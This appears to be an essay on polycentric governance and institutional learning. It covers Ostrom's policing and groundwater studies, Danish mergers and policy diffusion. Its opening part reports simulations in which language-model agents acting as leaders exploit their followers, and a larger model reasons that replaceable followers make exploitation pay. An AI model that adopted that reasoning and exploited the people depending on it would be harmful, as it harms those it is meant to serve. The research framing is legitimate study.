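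Five simulations started with one agent leading all the others, and the other five started with every agent independent. The researchers picked one volunteer at random as the first leader, and the rest chose whether to join.

After each period, the rules of the game forced exploited followers to leave. Leaders then decided whether to continue, and the remaining followers decided whether to stay. Agents without a group could volunteer to lead a new one, but only one volunteer could succeed each time. The others joined an available leader or stayed independent. An agent that had left a leader could not return immediately, but at each later opportunity it had a 50% chance of regaining the option to return.

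The researchers counted a period as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. By this measure 117 of the 200 periods were polycentric, 55 of them after a centralized start and 62 after a decentralized one. Every simulation had at least eight such periods, but none settled into a stable arrangement. Agents joined large groups to save money, their leaders exploited them, and the groups broke up and formed again. One group reached 14 members.

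The count overstates how polycentric the simulations were. Two groups of four would be enough to qualify, even if 14 other agents formed one large group and the remaining eight were alone. Agents spent only 24.6 percent of their time in groups of three to seven when the simulations started centralized, and 29.2 percent when they started decentralized.

Followers gained little. The researchers measured how much better off agents were than if they had all stayed independent, then calculated the shares of that gain that went to leaders and followers. Leaders took 91.9 percent of the gain after a decentralized start and 104.4 percent after a centralized one, so followers as a group would have done better in the centralized case if everyone had stayed independent. Part of the difference may come from the first period, when a centralized leader had 29 followers to exploit. But in later periods,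 followers were also exploited less often after a decentralized start (42.2 percent of their rounds) than after a centralized one (52.9 percent).

Competing leaders appeared without anyone designing them, but they did not protect their followers very well. The agents could not talk to each other, though, and each follower knew only how leaders had treated it, so a leader could exploit one follower without affecting its reputation among the rest. In the common-pool game, discussion made the largest difference. The human players there were also free to care about fairness, whereas the prompts directed these agents to care about their own payoffs. The simulations show how exit works among isolated and selfish agents, and better-informed agents might use it more effectively.

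Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention other 2026 experiments with groups of AI agents. Faulkner and colleagues introduced elected leaders, and Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of sustaining cooperation, including reputation, mediation and contracts. Those researchers supplied the institutions, whereas the agents in *The Delegation Dilemma* chose whether to have one leader, several or none.

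### When leaders can replace the people who leave

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the same decisions the Luna agents had faced, with the same information and history. Sol's answers did not affect the simulations.

| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered to lead | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Began exploiting at least one more follower | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| Did so in groups of three to seven | 20.8% | 31.5% |
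| Did so in groups of more than seven | 28.0% | 44.0% |

Almost every agent wanted to lead, so willingness to lead predicted little about how an agent would use its power. Both models also exploited followers in groups of three to seven, where the threat that followers would leave should have stopped them.

The formula assumes that nobody replaces a follower who leaves, but in the simulations former followers could return and new ones could join. Exit therefore restrains a leader only if the empty place is hard to fill. In a group of seven, the gain of 1.96 from exploiting a follower outweighs the loss unless the place stays empty for about 200 rounds, twice the length of a simulation. Even in a group of three, exploitation benefits the leader if a replacement arrives within two periods.

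Sol's explanations often made this point. In 440 cases Sol chose to exploit someone and Luna did not. When the researchers sorted the written explanations by theme, turnover and replacement accounted for 64.5 percent of Sol's and 15 percent of Luna's. Luna mostly stressed the lasting increase in its share of the cost, so its reasoning was closer than Sol's to the formula but further from the game they were actually playing.

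Better calculation does not fully explain Sol's behavior. A leader who intends to exploit a follower should start in the first round, since the follower will leave at the end of the period no matter when the exploitation starts. But Sol often waited until the second, third or fourth round. A model's written explanation may also differ from what caused its choice, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge.

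Companies and governments can often replace the people who leave. A landlord in a crowded city loses little when a badly treated tenant moves out, even if the city has hundreds of other landlords. The number of alternatives is therefore a poor measure of how much power people get from being able to leave. That power depends more on how long a departure hurts whoever caused it.

### Separate leaders with the same habits

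Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish behavioral diversity from structural polycentricity, which means only that several centers share authority. Thirty towns with thirty councils are structurally polycentric, but they lack behavioral diversity if all the councils would respond to a water shortage in the same way.

Sol and Luna made the same decision about whether to exploit in 65.7 percent of the matched cases. If they had chosen independently, each exploiting at the same rate as it did here, they would have agreed about 53 percent of the time. The models were somewhat alike but often differed, so replacing one with the other could change how a leader behaved even if the formal structure stayed the same.

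The comparison does not measure how much the Luna leaders differed from one another. Every agent in a simulation ran on the same model, although each had its own history. Researchers could measure the differences by putting several copies of Luna in the same position and counting how often they chose alike. They could then repeat the simulations with leaders running on different models. Commercial language models often give similar answers to open-ended questions, so even leaders running on different companies' models might be less diverse than one would expect from their number.

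## Field comparisons of policing, local government and shared resources

In the laboratory, researchers could judge an institution by how much money its members earned. Police departments have no such measure, so when Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues began comparing them around 1970, they first had to decide how to recognize good policing. Their comparisons became some of the best-known evidence for polycentric government, but most examined departments only once, so they provide little evidence about learning. Southern California's groundwater basins provide more, because neighboring groups of pumpers faced much the same problem one after another.

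### Similar neighborhoods with different police

In 1967 a presidential task force recommended merging small police departments. When Elinor Ostrom checked its evidence, she found mainly lists of how many officers each department employed. The commission behind the task force had also paid for a national survey about crime and the police, but it did not record the size of the jurisdictions where respondents lived.

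Ostrom's group compared neighborhoods that had similar residents but were served by police forces of very different sizes. They asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, how quickly the police came, and what they thought of the police. If the neighborhoods were otherwise alike, the police are a likely reason for any difference in the answers.

When Indianapolis merged with the surrounding county, some towns kept their own services. In an early study, Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker compared policing in three of these towns with policing in three similar city neighborhoods. According to *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the town forces did better on most measures and about as well on the others.

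Most of the early studies covered white, middle-class areas, where people who disliked their police could move fairly easily. Black families had far fewer choices, because white resistance kept them out of most suburbs. *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* (Ostrom and Whitaker, 1974) therefore compared two independent Black villages, Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, with three Black neighborhoods in Chicago. The study matched the two groups' social and economic characteristics as closely as possible, but a major difference in housing remained. Both villages were among the poorest municipalities in the area.

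Phoenix had four full-time and fifteen part-time officers, and East Chicago Heights had six full-time and five part-time. Part-timers earned $1.60 an hour. Patrol cars spent long periods awaiting repair, and a lieutenant in one village usually drove his own car. Chicago's police department had more than 12,500 officers and was one of the best trained and best financed in the country. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police, while Chicago spent an estimated $500,000 or more on policing each of the three neighborhoods.

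Roughly 210 villagers and 290 Chicago residents took part in the survey. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer.

| | Two villages | Three Chicago neighborhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Had not been a victim of crime in the past year | 75 | 74 |
| Did not stay at home for fear of crime | 58 | 45 |
| Said police arrived within five minutes when called | 60 | 48 |
| Said their own police treated them fairly when stopping them | 77 | 70 |
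| Believed police treat everyone equally | 46 | 18 |
| Believed police look out for the average citizen | 56 | 36 |
| Believed police do not take bribes | 37 | 21 |
| Believed they could get redress for mistreatment | 67 | 66 |

Ostrom and Whitaker found no measure on which Chicago clearly did better. Some of the differences rest on few people, since only 30 villagers and 44 Chicago residents reported an arrival time. Villagers were also more likely to agree that the police had a right to take any action necessary (61 percent against 38). The researchers counted this in the villages' favor. It may show trust, but counting it as a good result is odd in a study of whether residents can control their police.

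The difference in spending is striking even if the villages' police were only as good as Chicago's. Ostrom's 1975 article reports that Chicago spent fourteen times as much per resident, but the 1974 study compared total spending in each area, so the per-resident figure holds only if the areas had similar populations. The villages also had outside help. The county sheriff did their investigations and laboratory work, which their budgets did not show, and one village had until recently paid for most of its policing with traffic fines, many presumably from drivers passing through on a national highway.

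### Faster responses in St. Louis

The St. Louis study was much larger. In 1972 researchers interviewed nearly 4,000 people in 44 neighborhoods served by 29 police agencies, matching the neighborhoods by wealth, home ownership and age. Parks's *Victims' Satisfaction with Police* examined how long people who had reported a crime against their household said they had waited for the police.

| Officers in the department | Victims reporting | Police arrived within 10 minutes | Took more than 20 minutes |
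|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 106 | 62% | 17% |
| 11 to 75 | 186 | 68% | 17% |
| More than 400 | 100 | 45% | 34% |

When police arrived in less than five minutes, 90 percent of people were satisfied with the response, compared with 43 percent when police took more than 20 minutes. Officers from large and small departments did much the same things once they arrived.

The largest group contained only two departments, those of the city and county of St. Louis, so their slowness may have had causes other than size. Black victims were also about twice as likely as white victims to report a wait of more than 20 minutes, and Parks did not separate the effect of race from that of department size. He called the link between size and speed weak and warned against basing strong recommendations on it.

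Small departments could plausibly be quicker, though, because a larger share of their officers patrol. Parks (1979), in *Assessing the Influence of Organization on Performance*, found that the smallest agencies in St. Louis assigned almost every officer to patrol. A town can do this if somebody else runs the crime laboratory, and the Ostroms thought a patchwork of governments could work by dividing services this way.

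### Whether the ratings can be trusted

Matching cannot remove every difference between a town and a city neighborhood. People who value local control may choose an independent town, or stay there longer and come to know its officers. In the Chicago study, more than half of the villagers had lived in their village for over ten years. But 37 percent of the villagers lived in public housing, while none of the Chicago residents did. Ostrom and Whitaker expected this difference to lower the villages' ratings.

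Parks ran two tests of whether residents are good judges of police work. Both appear in *Understanding Police Agency Performance* (1984), a National Institute of Justice collection edited by Whitaker. In one, residents' accounts of meeting the police agreed closely with those of trained observers who had seen the same encounters. In the other, residents' impressions of response times in their neighborhood correlated with objective measures.

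These tests support people's reports of what happened more than their general opinions. A resident who believes that police treat everyone equally has seen only a few of their encounters. Ostrom and Whitaker cited research in Milwaukee's Black neighborhoods, where the police had such a bad reputation that residents who had good experiences with them did not rate them correspondingly well. A similar reputation may explain part of the gap between Chicago and the villages. *Riding in cars with boys* (Boettke, Palagashvili and Lemke, 2013) nevertheless defends Ostrom's surveys and fieldwork as essential for studying arrangements that are neither simple markets nor simple states. The defense is strongest for services partly meant to make people feel safe and fairly treated.

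Medium-sized departments may do better than either very small or very large ones. Ostrom and Parks also studied about 2,000 people in 109 cities and found that ratings fell slightly as cities grew, while the cost per resident rose. But the relationship changed direction at about 20,000 residents in suburbs and 100,000 in central cities.

It is also unclear why smaller departments would do better. Ostrom (1974), in *Community, Public Services and Responsiveness*, suggested that professional reforms had taught officers in large cities to care less about the public. She cited a survey of Chicago police sergeants in which the share who thought it important that citizens liked them fell from 80 to 60 percent over five years of reform. *Community Policing on American Indian Reservations* objects that neighborhood police can also serve their own interests and neglect the long term, and that Ostrom's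 earliest work does not explain why they would do so less than large departments.

Familiarity with the streets is probably only a small part of the answer. In the National Institute of Justice collection, Stephen Mastrofski studied 42 neighborhoods and found that giving officers small, permanent beats had little effect on their style of policing, except perhaps where there was little violence. He also described an experiment in Cincinnati that made teams of officers responsible for particular areas, where informal contact between police and residents had hardly changed after 30 months. A large department can therefore assign officers to small areas without getting the results of a small department. Residents' power over an independent department might make the difference, as the Ostroms believed, but none of these studies isolated its effect.

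### Many patrol forces and few laboratories

In the mid-1970s the researchers moved from comparing neighborhoods to comparing whole metropolitan areas. The 80 areas they studied had many police forces, but according to Ostrom, they seldom found two departments providing the same service to the same people.

Parks and Ostrom then asked whether police departments did more with their money in areas with more departments. Using data on over 400 municipal departments, they counted two outputs: crimes cleared by an arrest, and patrol units available to answer calls. Departments give these different weights, so the researchers drew a curve through the best results for each mix of the two and measured how far each department fell short. Suppose a department clears 30 crimes and fields one patrol unit for every $100,000 in salaries. If the best departments with the same mix clear 60 crimes and field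 two units for the same amount, it is 50 percent efficient.

The best departments in areas with many patrol forces produced more per officer than the best in areas with few. Efficiency was also higher where only a few producers handled radio communication and laboratory work. Together, these findings fit the argument that patrols and laboratories need organizations of different sizes. They count against both merging all departments and having each department provide every service itself.

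But Parks and Ostrom rightly called their results preliminary. They had not yet controlled for differences between the areas. The comparison also relies on the best performers, and a larger group of departments will tend to include more extreme results by luck alone. Arrests and patrol cars are also not the same as safety, and Ostrom had warned in 1975 that departments under pressure to look productive might inflate such figures.

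Parks and Ostrom thought institutional learning might explain the pattern. Chiefs in such areas meet regularly and can compare methods. Residents hear about other towns' police from friends or notice them when passing through, which makes it harder for a chief to hide inefficiency and keep the job. But Parks and Ostrom had data from only one period, so they could not observe this learning.

Some of Parks and Ostrom's other results suggest that learning was slow. Among departments with 30 or fewer officers, the efficient ones typically cleared 68 percent more crimes than the typical department for the same salary spending. Among those with more than 150 officers, the gap was 26 percent. The gap among small departments would probably be narrower if they were good at copying their best neighbors, although some of it reflects differences in regional wages and in how much departments emphasized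 arrests. Efficient departments were also more common in the South and Southwest, where many forces were young. Parks and Ostrom suspected that older departments were still burdened by decisions made years before.

### What happened to local policing later

Many American police forces later adopted community policing, which was supposed to bring officers closer to residents. In *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System*, Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili reassessed Ostrom's findings in light of this experience and concluded that community policing had generally been ineffective and often did not last. They blamed the way federal, state and local agencies influenced each other, which led local police to put federal initiatives ahead of residents' concerns and to become more militarized.

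Boettke, Palagashvili and Piano (2017), in *Federalism and the Police*, explain part of this with a theory of "fiscal attention". Police chiefs have a reason to attend to whoever funds them, so depending on federal grants instead of residents' taxes gives them a reason to shift their attention from what residents want to what earns the next grant. The department remains legally independent, but residents lose some of their power over it.

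If this explanation is right, the later system was no longer polycentric enough to count against Ostrom's theory. A fair test would compare departments that depended heavily on federal money with similar ones that did not, to see whether community policing lasted longer in the second group.

Evidence from St. Louis is less favorable to polycentric policing. Decades after Parks's study, the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing research organization, found that training, pay and professional standards varied widely among the region's departments. It also described a "muni shuffle", in which officers who lost their jobs for misconduct or poor performance quickly found work in a neighboring town. Hiring them could cost less than recruiting and training someone new.

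Having many departments thus gave bad officers a way to escape correction. One town had learned that an officer was unfit, but the next had a financial reason to ignore it. A defender of polycentric government can reply that general rules should prevent this, for example by letting a state revoke an officer's license to work in any department. The departments would remain independent, but someone above the towns would have to make and enforce the rule.

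### How groundwater pumpers learned from their neighbors

A groundwater basin stores water in layers of sand and gravel. If people pump out more than flows back in, the water level falls, and near the coast seawater can enter and ruin the supply. Cities, water companies and farms around Los Angeles were overpumping by the 1930s. Anyone who cut back alone left more water for everyone else to take. California law further discouraged restraint, because a person who openly took water from an overdrawn basin for five years could gain a lasting right to it.

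Elinor Ostrom wrote her doctoral thesis on one of these basins and compared several in *Governing the Commons* (1990). William Blomquist's *Dividing the Waters* (1992) extended the comparison to eight. In the Raymond Basin, Pasadena was by far the largest pumper, and in 1937 it sued the other major users. The city had to pay much of the cost of the suit, but it also stood to gain the most because it used so much of the water. It was therefore less tempted to wait for someone else to act first than the equal-sized towns in the ambulance example were.

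The court asked state engineers to find out how much water the basin could supply. They reported in 1943 that users were pumping about 30,000 acre-feet a year and could safely take about 22,000. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Once they had these figures, nearly all the users soon agreed to reduce their pumping in proportion to their past use. A judge made the limits binding in 1944, and a state official monitored them. Users could also lease or sell their pumping rights to others who needed more water.

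Pumpers in the neighboring West Basin filed a similar suit in 1945. Their problem was harder because the basin had hundreds of users and seawater was already coming in. State engineers concluded that safe pumping would require a cut of about two-thirds, which few users could accept. Most agreed to interim limits in 1955, but the final judgment didn't come until 1961 and still allowed them to take about twice the basin's natural supply. They bought imported water to make up the difference, and pumped fresh water into the ground along the coast to hold back the seawater.

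Ostrom watched the same water companies, city utilities and oil companies discuss the problem at monthly meetings of a private association, fight over it in court, and ask the legislature and then the voters for a special district to replenish the groundwater. The association let pumpers share information, the court could bind those who refused to cooperate, and the district could tax pumping to pay for replacement water.

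Water users in the Central Basin had watched what happened in the neighboring West Basin. They already had a water association, and the new replenishment district covered both basins. When the district filed suit in January 1962, the main pumpers agreed on interim limits within the year.

| Basin | Suit filed | Final trial-court judgment | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 1937 | 1944 | 7 years |
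| West | 1945 | 1961 | 16 years |
| Central | 1962 | 1965 | Under 4 years |

The later basins copied the Raymond Basin's method of establishing the facts, negotiating proportional cuts, and having a court make the agreement binding. Central Basin also copied West Basin's use of early interim limits, which stopped the race to pump while the case continued. Central Basin settled about twelve years faster than West Basin, even though it had more users. The shorter case must also have saved a great deal in legal and engineering fees.

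This comes close to the definition of institutional learning, because people changed their rules after seeing what had worked nearby, and the new rules lasted. But other factors explain some of the time saved. By 1962 imported water was more readily available, which made limits on pumping easier to accept, and the replenishment district already existed. West Basin had also been able to copy Raymond Basin, yet its case took more than twice as long.

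The basins' solutions varied. Orange County taxed pumping and used the money to refill its basin, without giving each user a fixed limit. In the Main San Gabriel Basin, the limits changed each year with the water supply. This variety gave later users more approaches to compare. But farther inland, people in the Mojave area began a similar lawsuit in the 1960s and abandoned it in 1976. Their basin was much larger, and its users had less in common. They did not obtain a court judgment until the 1990s.

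The state did much to make this learning possible. Its courts enforced the agreements, its engineers supplied the figures, and its legislature let residents create new districts. A state agency might have imposed limits sooner, but nobody can know how well that would have worked. The basins show that independent local groups can learn from each other when a larger government provides reliable facts and enforceable rules. Much of the replacement water came from the Colorado River and northern California, so solving the local shortage increased the demands on rivers elsewhere.

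### Design principles and nested enterprises

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared these basins with fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, some of them centuries old. She looked for features that the lasting arrangements shared and the failures often lacked. She called them design principles, and seven of them apply even to small systems:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
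- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most users can help change the rules.
- Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves.
- Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated violations.
- People have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- Higher authorities respect the users' right to organize.

The eighth principle applies to resources that belong to larger systems. Ostrom found that people in the lasting examples organized their work in nested enterprises, meaning local bodies joined in larger ones that handle what the local bodies cannot. Farmers along one ditch can decide whose turn it is to take water, but if their canal supplies twenty other ditches, they need an organization of all the canal's users to decide how much each ditch gets. If several canals depend on one river, those organizations also need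 a way to deal with each other, because good rules at one level may fail without rules at the next.

One of Ostrom's examples was a federation that nine irrigation associations in the Philippines formed to maintain a river dam made of brush and other local materials. Floods often destroyed the dam, and no association could easily have rebuilt it alone. The federation organized the work, while each association still distributed its own water and disciplined its own members. Similarly, in California, individual pumpers belonged to basin associations, a replenishment district served two basins, and a regional agency imported water for all of them.

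The larger body takes on particular jobs but does not run the smaller bodies. This leaves open who decides that a job has become too big for the local level. Officials of the larger body may reach that conclusion too soon, while local officials may reach it too late.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás examined 91 studies that tested the principles. They found strong support for the principles overall but divided three of them into two parts each. For example, they separated monitoring users from monitoring the resource. A village may catch everyone who exceeds the fishing limit and still fail to notice that the limit is too high.

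The review is a much broader test than Ostrom's original cases, but most of the studies it covers are not experiments. Researchers chose which communities to study and often judged the rules after they knew the outcome. They also often counted an arrangement as successful if it had lasted or protected the resource, and an arrangement can do both for centuries without any change in its rules. The principles most relevant to learning are that users can change the rules and that somebody monitors the resource, because together these let people discover and correct mistakes.

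### When several governments tax the same people

Nested bodies can also cost more. Christopher Berry's *Imperfect Union* (2009) argues that when many single-purpose governments tax the same residents, they overuse the shared tax base, much as boats overfish shared waters. Suppose a tenth of a county's residents use its library heavily. If everyone pays equally, this group pays only $10 of every $100 a separate library district spends, so it will favor any $100 of spending that it values at more than $10. Its members are also the most likely to vote in a library election. Park users and hospital staff can do the same in their own districts, and the total tax bill rises even if no district's demands look excessive.

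In an earlier article, *Piling On* (2008), Berry compared American counties and found that those with more overlapping governments collected more local revenue. He estimated the effect at about a tenth of all local revenue. Counties where people want more services may also create more districts, so the number of districts may not explain all of the difference.

Defenders of polycentric government can cite a 1974 study by a California state task force, which Ostrom summarized. It found that an area's total local spending per resident did not rise with its number of governments, and that special districts often met real needs such as irrigation. But that number can include both governments that sit side by side and governments that overlap. Ten neighboring towns compete for residents, and each taxes its own people, while ten districts covering one town all tax the same people. The police studies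 mostly concerned departments side by side, so Berry's results do not contradict them, but his results are a reason not to assume that overlap is as beneficial as competition. Limiting the total tax, or electing all the districts' officials on one day, might reduce the problem without abolishing the districts.

### Municipal mergers in Denmark

Places that choose to merge usually differ from those that don't, which makes the effects of merging hard to measure. Denmark came closer to a fair test in 2007, when a national reform reduced the number of municipalities from 271 to 98. The government strongly pressed municipalities with fewer than 20,000 residents to merge, while many larger ones stayed as they were.

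Jens Blom-Hansen, Kurt Houlberg, Søren Serritzlew and Daniel Treisman compared spending in the two groups before and after the reform in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure* (2016). Merged municipalities saved money on administration, as reformers had predicted. But spending rose in some other areas and did not change for most services, so the researchers detected no overall savings.

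The Danish result counts against the expectation that mergers save money, but it also does not support the view that larger governments cost more. The American studies that Ostrom cited in 1975 had found that the cost per resident of services such as policing rose considerably after consolidation. The Danish result is probably a better guide to moderate mergers, because the reform gave places less choice about whether to merge. It is a poor guide to very large mergers, since the average new municipality had only about 55,000 residents.

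David Dreyer Lassen and Søren Serritzlew found in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy* (2011) that the mergers also made residents less confident that they could understand and take part in local politics. This matters because the Ostroms' argument relies on residents to notice mistakes and complain. Neither study measured whether the new municipalities became better or worse at learning, and Denmark still had 98 local governments that could experiment and compare results.

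### Towns with little to tax

Independence is less useful to a town that lacks the money to act on it. The two villages in the Chicago study could hardly pay their police, and their best officers left for better-paid jobs nearby once they had some experience. In effect, the villages were training police for richer towns. This free-riding discourages poor towns from investing in anything their neighbors can easily take.

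Federal grants did little to help. The villages were too small and poor to qualify for most of them, and the main funding available was for studying a merger of their police forces with those of neighboring, mostly white communities. They applied for a grant to consider sharing records and laboratory services, but were turned down because they were seven miles apart. Later they joined five other communities to propose a crime prevention program, but that application failed because none of the seven could pay the required share of the cost.

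Ostrom and Whitaker replied that larger governments do not necessarily redistribute much to the poor, and that money alone does not make officials responsive. Chicago probably spent more on policing the three Black neighborhoods than it collected from them for that purpose, yet their residents were no more satisfied than the villagers. Ostrom and Whitaker wanted state and federal governments to give poor communities money while leaving them in control. Both village mayors said their small share of the state income tax was already important. The proposal is good in principle, but the later history of federal police grants shows that the government providing the money may also want to decide how the police use it.

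### Power that the formal structure hides

Tiffany Morrison and colleagues argued in *The Black Box of Power in Polycentric Environmental Governance* (2019) that researchers had paid too little attention to power. They distinguished among the formal power to write rules, the practical power to decide how to apply them, and the power to shape how people understand a problem. For example, a mining company might have no vote on a river council but supply all of the council's data. The council's many independent members would then all rely on one interested party to tell them whether anything was wrong.

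Morrison's earlier study, *Evolving Polycentric Governance of the Great Barrier Reef* (2017), shows why this matters for learning. Between 1975 and 2011, many national, state, local and international bodies became involved in protecting Australia's reef. From 2005 onward, political and economic changes began to weaken their work, even though the network of organizations remained dense and stable. The network's complexity made the decline harder to see, and counting the centers of decision would not have revealed it.

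A defender could answer that powerful interests also capture single governments. Having several centers gives the losers somewhere else to appeal, but this helps only those who can get a hearing. In the Raymond Basin, the pumpers who negotiated the limits based each user's share on past pumping, so those who had pumped the most received the largest rights to the remaining water.

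## Studies of whether governments learn from each other

In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to open an ice business and let officials refuse one if existing companies already met the demand. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that the Court should have let Oklahoma try the law. He wrote that a state may serve as a laboratory, experimenting without putting the rest of the country at risk if the experiment fails. He didn't say whether other states would study the result, although people who call the states "laboratories of democracy" usually assume that they do.

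The water users of California's Central Basin studied their neighbors' results, but that is only one case. To find out how common such learning is, political scientists and economists have traced hundreds of laws as they spread from one government to another, a process they call policy diffusion. They can usually tell that a law spread, but it is much harder to find out why.

### Four reasons to copy a neighbor

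Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, describe four ways a policy spreads between governments: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. A city council that adopts its neighbor's restaurant smoking ban may have learned from the neighbor that the ban works. Under competition, it may have already wanted a ban but waited for the neighbor to act first so that its restaurants wouldn't lose customers. Under imitation, it may want to look like the bigger city next door, and under coercion, a higher government may have pushed it to act. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. Their example of coercion is the federal government's threat to withhold highway money, which made states lower their speed limits and raise their drinking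 ages.

Only the first of these is institutional learning. The other three can spread a bad rule as easily as a good one, because they don't require anyone to look at the rule's results.

Shipan and Volden studied three kinds of rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000: restrictions on smoking in government buildings, on smoking in restaurants, and on young people's access to cigarettes. They could not observe why councils adopted rules, so they looked for circumstances in which each mechanism should have the most effect. The table shows how each circumstance changed the odds that a city would adopt a rule in a given year. The last column converts the estimates from their combined model into percentages.

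| Mechanism | Circumstance | Change in odds, examined separately | Change in odds, allowing for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Other cities' rules cover another 10 percent of the state's population | +49% | +38% |
| Competition | Three nearby cities of equal size lack the rule | −14% | −9% |
| Imitation | The nearest larger city has the rule | About +200% | +58% |
| Coercion | The state has its own law on the subject | −26% | −29% |
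| Coercion | The state forbids local rules | −94% | −94% |

The effect of imitation shrinks the most in the last column, because a city whose larger neighbor has a rule often has many other examples to learn from. It also faded by nearly half after two years, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This makes sense if evidence stays useful longer than a fashion lasts. Larger cities seemed to learn more and to be less sensitive to competition and imitation, which fits poorly with the Ostroms' high hopes for small governments. A small city may hear its residents' complaints sooner but have nobody on staff to read about other cities' rules.

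The measure of learning is the weakest part of the study. It captures a city's opportunity to learn, and a useless rule that many cities had adopted would have produced the same number. Shipan and Volden chose to study antismoking rules partly because later research found that the rules worked and because cities seldom repealed them. Learning is therefore a plausible explanation, but the study does not show that any council acted on other cities' results.

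The evidence on coercion is much clearer. The tobacco industry was losing in the cities, so it pressed state legislatures to forbid local rules. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which allowed three months before its ban on new local rules took effect. Local governments passed 89 new regulations in those three months, compared with 16 in all the years before. The state law then ended this surge of local trials.

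Overlapping authority may also have helped the tobacco industry's opponents. Cities tended to adopt more antismoking rules in states where tobacco lobbyists made up a larger share of all lobbyists. Shipan and Volden tentatively suggest that campaigners who expected to lose in the state legislature turned to cities instead.

### Whether governments copy success

A better test would be whether governments copy policies that work and ignore policies that fail. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) applied this test to the Children's Health Insurance Program, which gives states federal money to insure children but lets them design much of the program. The study covered changes states made between 1998 and 2001. For each year, it paired each state with every other state and checked whether the first had moved its program closer to the second's.

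States were more likely to copy states with successful programs than states with failing ones. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and it mattered more for changes made by legislatures than by administrative agencies. States also tended to follow states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbors. This makes sense if they were learning, since a program that works in one state is more likely to work in a similar one.

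However, Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, showed that the usual way of comparing pairs of states greatly overstates copying. If twenty states independently make the same change, some years before others, the later states will appear in the data to have copied the earlier ones. Boehmke proposed a correction and showed that it changed the conclusions of a study of state policies on pain management.

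Boehmke's example did not use Volden's data, and the bias does not obviously explain Volden's main result. The bias makes all early adopters look influential, whereas Volden found a difference between successes and failures. The bias could produce that difference only if states were already moving toward the successful programs for other reasons. That is possible, because states under similar pressure to save money might independently find similar ways to do it.

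*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, by Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter, compares governments that learn only from their own trials with governments that also learn from each other's. Both can produce much the same pattern of adoptions, so the spread of a law across the country is weak evidence that governments learned from each other.

### Following the party

American states once mostly followed nearby states, but since 2000 they have followed states of the same party. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they looked at the 15 states closest to it. If 16 states had adopted the policy, chance alone would put about five of them among those 15, so five gives a score close to 0 and ten gives a score close to 1. They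 calculated similar scores for states that were alike in population and economy, in presidential voting, and in which party controlled the government. They then estimated how well each score predicted adoption. A higher number in the table means a stronger prediction.

| States that resemble each other in | Earlier decade | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 |
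| Presidential vote | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 |
| Party with full control of the state government | No consistent effect before 2000 | 0.64 |

One explanation is that voters in Republican and Democratic states have come to want different things. DellaVigna and Kim tested this using surveys of voters' policy views and data on migration between states. Allowing for these reduced the effect of the presidential vote from 0.41 to 0.29 in the 33 states with enough survey data, but reduced the effect of party control only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that, from 1990 onward, when one party gained the governorship and both houses of the legislature, the chance of adopting a policy that leaned its way rose by about 2 percentage points relative to policies that leaned the other way. That is a large change, given that the average chance of adopting any given policy in a given year was about 5 percent.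 Before 1990, such a victory made no detectable difference.

State decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, have become more partisan. When the program began in 1966, a state's voting record did not predict how soon it joined, and nearly every state had joined within four years. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states federal money to expand Medicaid to more adults, covering the whole cost for newly eligible people at first and 90 percent later. States joined this expansion along party lines, even though the Republican-voting states that held out had a larger share of people who stood to benefit.

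In an article by Andrews (2015), the economist Steven Callander points out that the Affordable Care Act itself adopted elements of the health reform Massachusetts had enacted under a Republican governor, Mitt Romney. In this case the national government seems to have learned from a state more readily than many states did.

DellaVigna and Kim mostly describe patterns and do not claim to know what caused them. They had no measure of whether most of the policies worked. Among the policies that economists had evaluated, the influence of party had grown for both effective and ineffective ones. This is discouraging, since one would hope that effective policies could cross party lines more easily.

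Following one's party is not always a failure to learn, though. A governor may reasonably trust an ally's account of how a program went. Governments of the same party also tend to answer to voters with similar interests, so they may try the same thing independently, as *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* warns. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) says that Democratic states may copy cannabis legalization from each other, for example, and Republican states may copy voter identification laws. Many people who disagree about these policies would still disagree even if they agreed about the effects.

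### Officials who will listen to the other side

Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, told local policymakers across the United States what other communities had done about commercial zoning and home foreclosures, then asked if the policymakers wanted to learn more. Both policies involved the kind of government intervention that the left tends to favor, and conservative officials were less interested than liberal ones.

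The researchers then varied the description at random. When they told conservatives that the policy had succeeded, or that Republicans had adopted it, about two-thirds wanted to learn more, the same share as among liberals who had received neither piece of information. So the conservatives' initial reluctance was real but fairly easy to overcome, and evidence of success reduced it as much as a party label did.

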